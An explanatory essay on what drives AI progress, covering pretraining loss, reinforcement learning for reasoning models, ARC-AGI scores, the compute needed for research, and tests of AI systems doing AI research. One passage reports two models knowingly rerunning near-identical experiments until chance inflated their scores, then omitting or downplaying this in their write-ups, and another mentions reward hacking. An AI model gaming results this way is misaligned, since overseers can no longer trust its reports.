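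Neither OpenAI's chart nor METR's calculation separates the effect of better methods from that of more compute, because both track loss over time. Raschka wants the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would show whether the newer models lie on the old scaling law, which would suggest that more compute lowered the loss, or below it, which would suggest that methods and data did.

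The compute needed for a given fall in loss depends on the irreducible loss, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows what that is. Suppose the slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers applied to OpenAI's code. With unchanged methods, going from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 21 times as much compute if the irreducible loss were 0.3, and about 134 times as much if it were 0.5.

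OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the research, according to Free Press Journal. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a similar reading based on public reports. On this reading, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused computing power at about the same time. On either account, ideas and hardware arrived together, much as they did for AlexNet. The steep stretch may therefore be partly catch-up, and two straight lines through 13 points cannot show how long it will last.

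### Kaplan's objections to loss

Pachocki published the figures because he wants AI companies to agree on limits to how low the loss may go before their safety methods catch up. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, whose name is attached to the superseded recipe, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it.

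His main reason is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
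| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 in capability with almost no change in loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

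Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once it had consequences, and that a cap on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue high scores.

The objection applies to past progress as well as to the proposed limits. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which its models improved greatly at mathematics and programming. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues also measured progress by loss, so their estimates don't capture gains of this kind. Conversely, Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two capability indexes when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, an ability that can raise test scores with little change in loss.

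## Reasoning models: a new training objective

OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, mainly because OpenAI had also trained it on a different objective. In pretraining, a model learns to give a high probability to whatever a person wrote next. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions to problems with known answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts learning from a fixed external dataset with learning from the model's own output. This is a new problem formulation because the objective changes from the probability of a text to the share of correct answers.

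Reasoning models are trained with mathematics that was already in use. InstructGPT's developers had used reinforcement learning to produce answers that people preferred. Their reward came from a second network trained to imitate human judgements, and a model can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes. Rewards for arithmetic and programming are much harder to cheat, because a simple rule can compare two numbers and test cases can check a program.

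### One training step

OpenAI announced the first model of this kind, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high school mathematics students in the United States, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but left the amounts of compute off its charts.

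The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and trained it further without any examples of human reasoning. Each step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each. For a simple question such as 17 × 24, a step works as follows:

1. A template tells the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, but not how to reason.
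2. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Some attempts guess a number immediately. Others work in parts: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408.
3. A rule gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 if not. It ignores the reasoning. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout, which this example leaves out.)
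4. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
5. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the scores. Two further terms keep the model from changing too much at once.

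Suppose three of the four correct attempts worked through the problem in parts, but only two of the twelve wrong ones did. The scores of the attempts that worked in parts add up to about +4, and the scores of the guesses add up to about −4. The model therefore becomes more likely to work in parts, although nobody rewarded it directly for doing so.

Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so Guo and colleagues added example conversations and further training to produce the released model, R1.

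The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every score is zero. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, while a model with a 0.01% chance on each attempt has only a 0.16% chance.

### A tenfold gain and a higher running cost

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models, meaning how many times more pretraining compute a non-reasoning model would need to match them. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, this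 was about nine times what GPT-4o actually used. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tests gave gains from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10.

They think the reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they grew out of. If so, the new objective improved performance for little extra training compute. But the estimate rests on few data points and on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The gain also varied by benchmark. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph.

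The running cost rose much more than the training cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that number by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Toby Ord objected in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that even without extended thinking, the new model's answers were about twice as long. He compared the two models at equal length and found that most of the improvement came from writing more.

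The last column of the table applies Shapley's rule to Ord's figures, assuming that the older model would gain nothing from writing at greater length.

| Test | Points gained from training, at equal length | Further points from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share (Ord) | Training's share (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 69% |
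| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 54% |

Ord's split counts the gain from training first, so it credits longer reasoning with all of the gain that requires both. He acknowledges that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. The Shapley column probably gives training too much credit, since an older model may also benefit somewhat from using more tokens. Under either split, the user pays for the extra tokens with every answer.

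### More reinforcement learning compute

At first, reinforcement learning used little compute. R1-Zero's training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours of their own to find out how accuracy grows with compute C, and fitted the curve

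R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For the best recipe, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000. Different recipes had different ceilings. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the curve is right, no amount of extra compute could have replaced this improvement in implementation.

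Reports from 2026 mostly describe the middle of the curve, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model to sustain this steady improvement over many thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern, including on problems the model had not trained on. Meta also penalised long thinking, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens before its answers lengthened again.

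Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far such curves can predict. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted a straight line and an S-curve, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Accuracy stayed closer to the straight line when the training problems were all mathematics, but levelled off when they added programming problems. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were unreliable for programming and planning.

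Improving models through reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's charts for o1 that thinking 100 times longer raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could make such large increases only because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025.

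Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replied that the evidence is thin because it consists of a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. Better methods can also change the slope, and the slope for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend is more than twice as steep as that for DeepSeek's algorithm. Running costs also fall quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. These points weaken Ord's forecast more than his account of the past, because o1 and o3 did rely on a low starting cost.

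### The record on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task.

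ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that scores depend on the number of actions as well as on finishing. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, out of a group of about 500.

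| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

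In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the older parts of a long game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% because the test discarded its reasoning after every action.

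For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of thinking. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, and the best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard setup. The standard setup is better for comparing models because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, while the adapted one is closer to how people play, since a person remembers the last move and the reason for it. The extra 37 points came from the software around the model, because its weights were the same in both setups. GPT-6.2 Astra had a gap of about 30 points, scoring 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

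The ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest that the new objective was not enough by itself. o3 scored only 3%, although it was already a reasoning model and OpenAI had trained it with more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. The later gains came after more of the same training, on more kinds of task, and on better pretrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 37.6% before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in early 2026. Companies do not publish enough about their training to divide the rest of the gain among these causes.

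### What the pretrained model contributes

Experiments on small models can separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to do this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Networks with lower loss after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Networks pretrained on more games also improved faster, and those with little pretraining gained little. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

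Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. They had pretrained their base model on a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore learned without human demonstrations only in the second stage of its training, reinforcement learning.

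It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that the model mainly settled on what worked. But 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare before training.

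Giving the models 1,024 attempts at each problem is a better test of what they could already do. On one planning task, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME that share fell, although the model became more accurate on a single attempt. Shen and colleagues found similarly mixed results in chess. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the network had given a probability below 5%, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move.

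An ability that a model rarely shows may be little more useful to a user than one it lacks, since nobody can pick the right answer out of a thousand without a way to check it. The new objective therefore deserves much of the credit for the first reasoning models, but its low cost depended on pretraining that companies had already paid for. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from 5% to 32% for a network of 20 million parameters.

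## How much hardware the search for new methods needs

The comparisons so far measure how much compute a method saves once it exists, and leave out the experiments that led researchers to it. If those experiments take a lot of compute, formulation and hardware are not separate causes of progress, and some of the progress credited to ideas is due to the hardware used to find them.

### Insight, scale and trial and error

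Some better methods come from insight alone. The proof that SLAM converges needed no new hardware, and roboticists could act on it with the computers they had. Other insights have to wait for faster hardware, as convolutional networks did between 1989 and 2012. Researchers also make a great deal of progress by trying many changes and keeping the few that work. Examples include Khatri and colleagues' 400,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning experiments and the thousands of test games used to develop Stockfish's handwritten formula.

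The difference matters if computing power stops growing. People could still have insights, but ideas that need larger machines would go unused. Trial and error would continue at the rate a fixed stock of chips allows, and would probably produce improvements more slowly as the easy ones ran out.

Real inventions often mix the three. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon, the optimiser that one of Byrnes's readers mentioned, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A contestant developed it through original mathematical work, but could also test each version in half an hour.

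### What known innovations took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for every experiment in the original paper. The last column of the table converts his figures into time on a single H100, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

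| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments | Time on one H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours |
| FlashAttention, faster code for attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.3 years |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 12 years |

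Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the compute used per innovation rose 2.5-fold a year. The compute that chips provide per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the increase came from larger budgets.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half on eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But if the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so a limit that would have had little effect in the past may become restrictive.

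Nine of the innovations took almost no arithmetic to test, because they only rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Several of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across a cluster, took a negligible number of operations to test but ran on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

The figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. Barnett therefore treats them as a lower bound on the compute people used. The compute they needed could be lower, since researchers with fewer chips might have planned more carefully. The hardware limit also appears to allow more of the innovations than it would, because his table gives hardware figures for only 23 of them and lacks figures for nine of the eleven that took the most compute.

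*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, is less optimistic about finding new methods with limited hardware. It separates advances that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added three of the first kind to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2: layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention. Together these gave a 3.5-fold gain, so people could have found and used them under a hardware limit. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training at that size and became important only when models grew too large for the available memory.

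Josephson counts the Transformer among the advances that depend on compute, with a gain of 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and guesses that such advances account for about 99% of past gains. That share is too high if gains multiply, because a 50-fold gain makes up only 76% of the total on a logarithmic scale when it is combined with a 3.5-fold one.

Josephson's example of progress under an actual limit is DeepSeek-V3. Export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is still a very large amount of computing. He expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of major advances without stopping smaller ones.

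The Transformer's inventors used eight chips and less compute than one H100 supplies in half a day. That was enough to show that the Transformer was better, but most of its advantage appeared only as training runs grew, so Barnett's figures only seem to contradict him. Gundlach and colleagues write more generally that scale-dependent methods "may appear modest at small scales", so a shortage of compute makes them harder to discover as well as harder to exploit.

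How much harder it is to find new methods with little hardware depends on whether small tests merely understate a method's advantage or rank the methods wrongly. Small tests understated the Transformer's advantage. They barely revealed the error in Kaplan's recipe for scaling language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected with experiments that used 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than their rivals in small tests and better in large ones. Researchers who rely on small tests would discard these methods, and nobody knows how many they have discarded.

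Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that the meaning of "small" has changed. A small experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale and far more than most university researchers have.

### Substitutes and complements

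Economists would ask whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, as when a careful researcher learns from one experiment what a careless one learns from ten. Complements are useful only together, like a bicycle's frame and wheels.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe both cases with one formula. If K is research compute and L is research labour, the effective research effort is

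F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and γ is one half, so F is 1. It then hires more researchers, or runs AI systems that do the same work, without buying more chips for experiments.

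| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Labour and compute both × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 100 |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers without adding chips can at most double the effort, because the chips limit how many experiments they can run. If σ is 2, a hundred times as many researchers accomplish 30 times as much on the same chips. The last column is the same in every row, so we can learn almost nothing about σ from periods when both inputs grew together, as they have for most of the history of AI.

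Whitfill and Wu estimated σ anyway by looking at how companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using about 26% more of it per researcher, σ is about 2.6. Their 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

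They then used a different input, research compute divided by the compute of the latest training run. This ratio is the relevant measure if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as that run. On that assumption, a laboratory whose research compute and training runs both grow tenfold can do no more experiments than before. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional labour adds nothing without more experiments.

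The data are not good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

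The amount of hardware needed depends on whether small experiments predict large ones, which Davidson and Josephson disagree about. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed because low-compute experiments may reveal little about the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

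### Machines as researchers

AI systems make research labour much more abundant. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI did with no more than broad human direction rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. But unlike a human researcher, an AI system needs compute even to come up with an idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts the compute that runs AI researchers separately from the compute for their experiments, and a shortage of either could hold research back.

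Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested such systems, which did worse when they had to define more of the problem themselves.

The most favourable results come from tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments on eight tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and returns the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

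The main measure is the ratio of the compute the expert needed to the compute the model needed to reach the same score, so a ratio of 2 means the model needed half as much. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The ratio for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

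A ratio of 2.3 means good judgement replaced more than half of the experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one had already finished. With this requirement, the model needed 1.38 times less compute, at 53% higher total cost, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

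Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model with web access sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published components, a few changed a component, and none contained a new one. Another 1,600 experiments from the best runs produced none either. The experts' submissions also contained no new components, so this result does not show a difference between models and people. Forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention, or the tasks may not reward it.

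The tasks have a clear score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt the harder version.

In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a goal, a score, and 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of improving a trained model. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it, and the models had no internet access.

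Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. The method seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

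Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without naming it. So the models struggled both to come up with the idea and to carry it out. But the test covers a single invention, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Nobody has measured how often a human team would find something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours, and many teams would probably fail.

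The systems did worst when they had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for GPUs. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data fed to a model for tables. The original papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

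The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken GPU machines and hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors', but they dropped the ambitious ones after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Simulated reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

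Both runs ended with more than half of the money for running the model unspent, so a larger compute budget would probably not have made them succeed.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. But the main model, Opus 4.8, was already dated. It scored 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, well below Opus 5.5, so newer systems may do better on open questions too.

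### Solving a problem and posing one

AI systems have been far more successful on problems that people had already stated exactly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an open question since the late 1970s. The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which is the same sum with every minus sign changed to plus. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both releases include versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

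A month earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about which problems are hard, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers this saves about 1%, before any extra overhead, so no program will run noticeably faster. The result matters because computer scientists had believed no such improvement existed and had used that belief to argue that many other problems were hard.

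Work of this kind needs no experiments on large models, so it comes closest to progress by insight alone. But the insight came from systems trained with enormous amounts of compute, and in each case people had supplied the formulation, including an exact standard for success, decades before a machine met that standard.

On 11 September, before either result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

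The distinction matters in practice for dividing credit. Roboticists benefited from the SLAM convergence proof because they learned from it which calculations were worth doing, and a proof that nobody understood would have helped them less. Solving a problem can also raise new questions, as the 3SUM result did by undermining arguments that relied on the old assumption. But if choosing questions takes a fifth of researchers' time and only people can do it, automating everything else would make research at most five times faster.

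There is little direct evidence on whether machines can choose well between research proposals. Researchers at Anthropic built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Models did worse than human researchers. The human standard is unreliable, since the raters agreed better than chance only after discussing their judgements, and the models had no such discussion. The test also measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have produced useful results.

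## Arguments about the bottleneck to general intelligence

AI systems now prove theorems that people stated decades ago, but they do much worse when they have to decide what is worth proving or measuring. Building general intelligence may be hard for a similar reason, since nobody has agreed on an exact statement of the problem. People who credit formulation for SLAM can turn this into an argument about what AI research lacks. The argument has no standard published version, so the following steps are a reconstruction:

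1. SLAM resisted roboticists until they stated it correctly, as one estimation problem, and then it yielded.
2. General intelligence has no agreed mathematical statement.
3. Faster computers help only with a problem that somebody has already stated, because otherwise there is nothing definite to compute.
4. The missing statement is therefore the bottleneck, and more hardware will not supply it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closest to this in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018). He describes how fast SLAM advanced once researchers had formalised it, and he thinks human-level AI will take hundreds of years. But he does not derive the forecast from SLAM, and he attributes SLAM's success to several things: a "formalized well defined problem, low cost robots, adequate computation", and competition among researchers all over the world.

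### Whether SLAM yielded to its formulation

In late 1984 Brooks and Raja Chatila independently realised that when a robot recognises an old landmark, it can work backwards through its observations and reduce all their uncertainties. Both published the idea in March 1985, with statistical models that Brooks calls not very good. He credits Durrant-Whyte and Leonard with a much better formalisation in 1991, although Smith and colleagues had written down the joint estimate in 1986. Hundreds of researchers then refined the method over about fifteen years, using cheap mobile robots that Brooks's company iRobot and others had begun to sell.

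Sensors held the field back as well. Longreads' *Kinect Hackers Are Changing the Future of Robotics* describes the sensors available before Microsoft's $150 Kinect as either expensive and bulky or cheap and inaccurate. The Kinect was a video game accessory, so robotics again benefited from hardware that gamers had paid for. Computers also limited what a robot could do with a finished map. According to *AMRs Way Back in 2020*, a Robust.AI blog post, route planners of the early 1980s took minutes on a $100,000 machine.

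Progress on simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) was gradual. Luca Carlone recalls in GPS Daily's *Expanding robot perception* that when he chose SLAM for his doctorate, many researchers believed there was "nothing more to say". He later worked on certifiable methods and on VGGT-SLAM. In *FutureMapping*, Davison (2018) still saw a big gap between what headsets and household robots need and what real products can compute.

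The history therefore supports a weaker claim than the argument requires. Roboticists could not have built consistent large maps without the joint formulation, but they had it for years before they could use it well.

### A formulation that nobody can compute

General intelligence does have a candidate formulation. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for predicting any sequence of zeros and ones. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data seen so far, x, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

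M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. Suppose the data are 010101, a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 35-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight, so between these two the rule strongly favours 0.

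Solomonoff proved that the rule learns from little data. If a K-bit program generates the sequence, the squared errors of the predictions total at most about 0.35K, however long the sequence is. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the rule to action with AIXI, an idealised agent. It weights every program that could be producing its observations as Solomonoff's rule does, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

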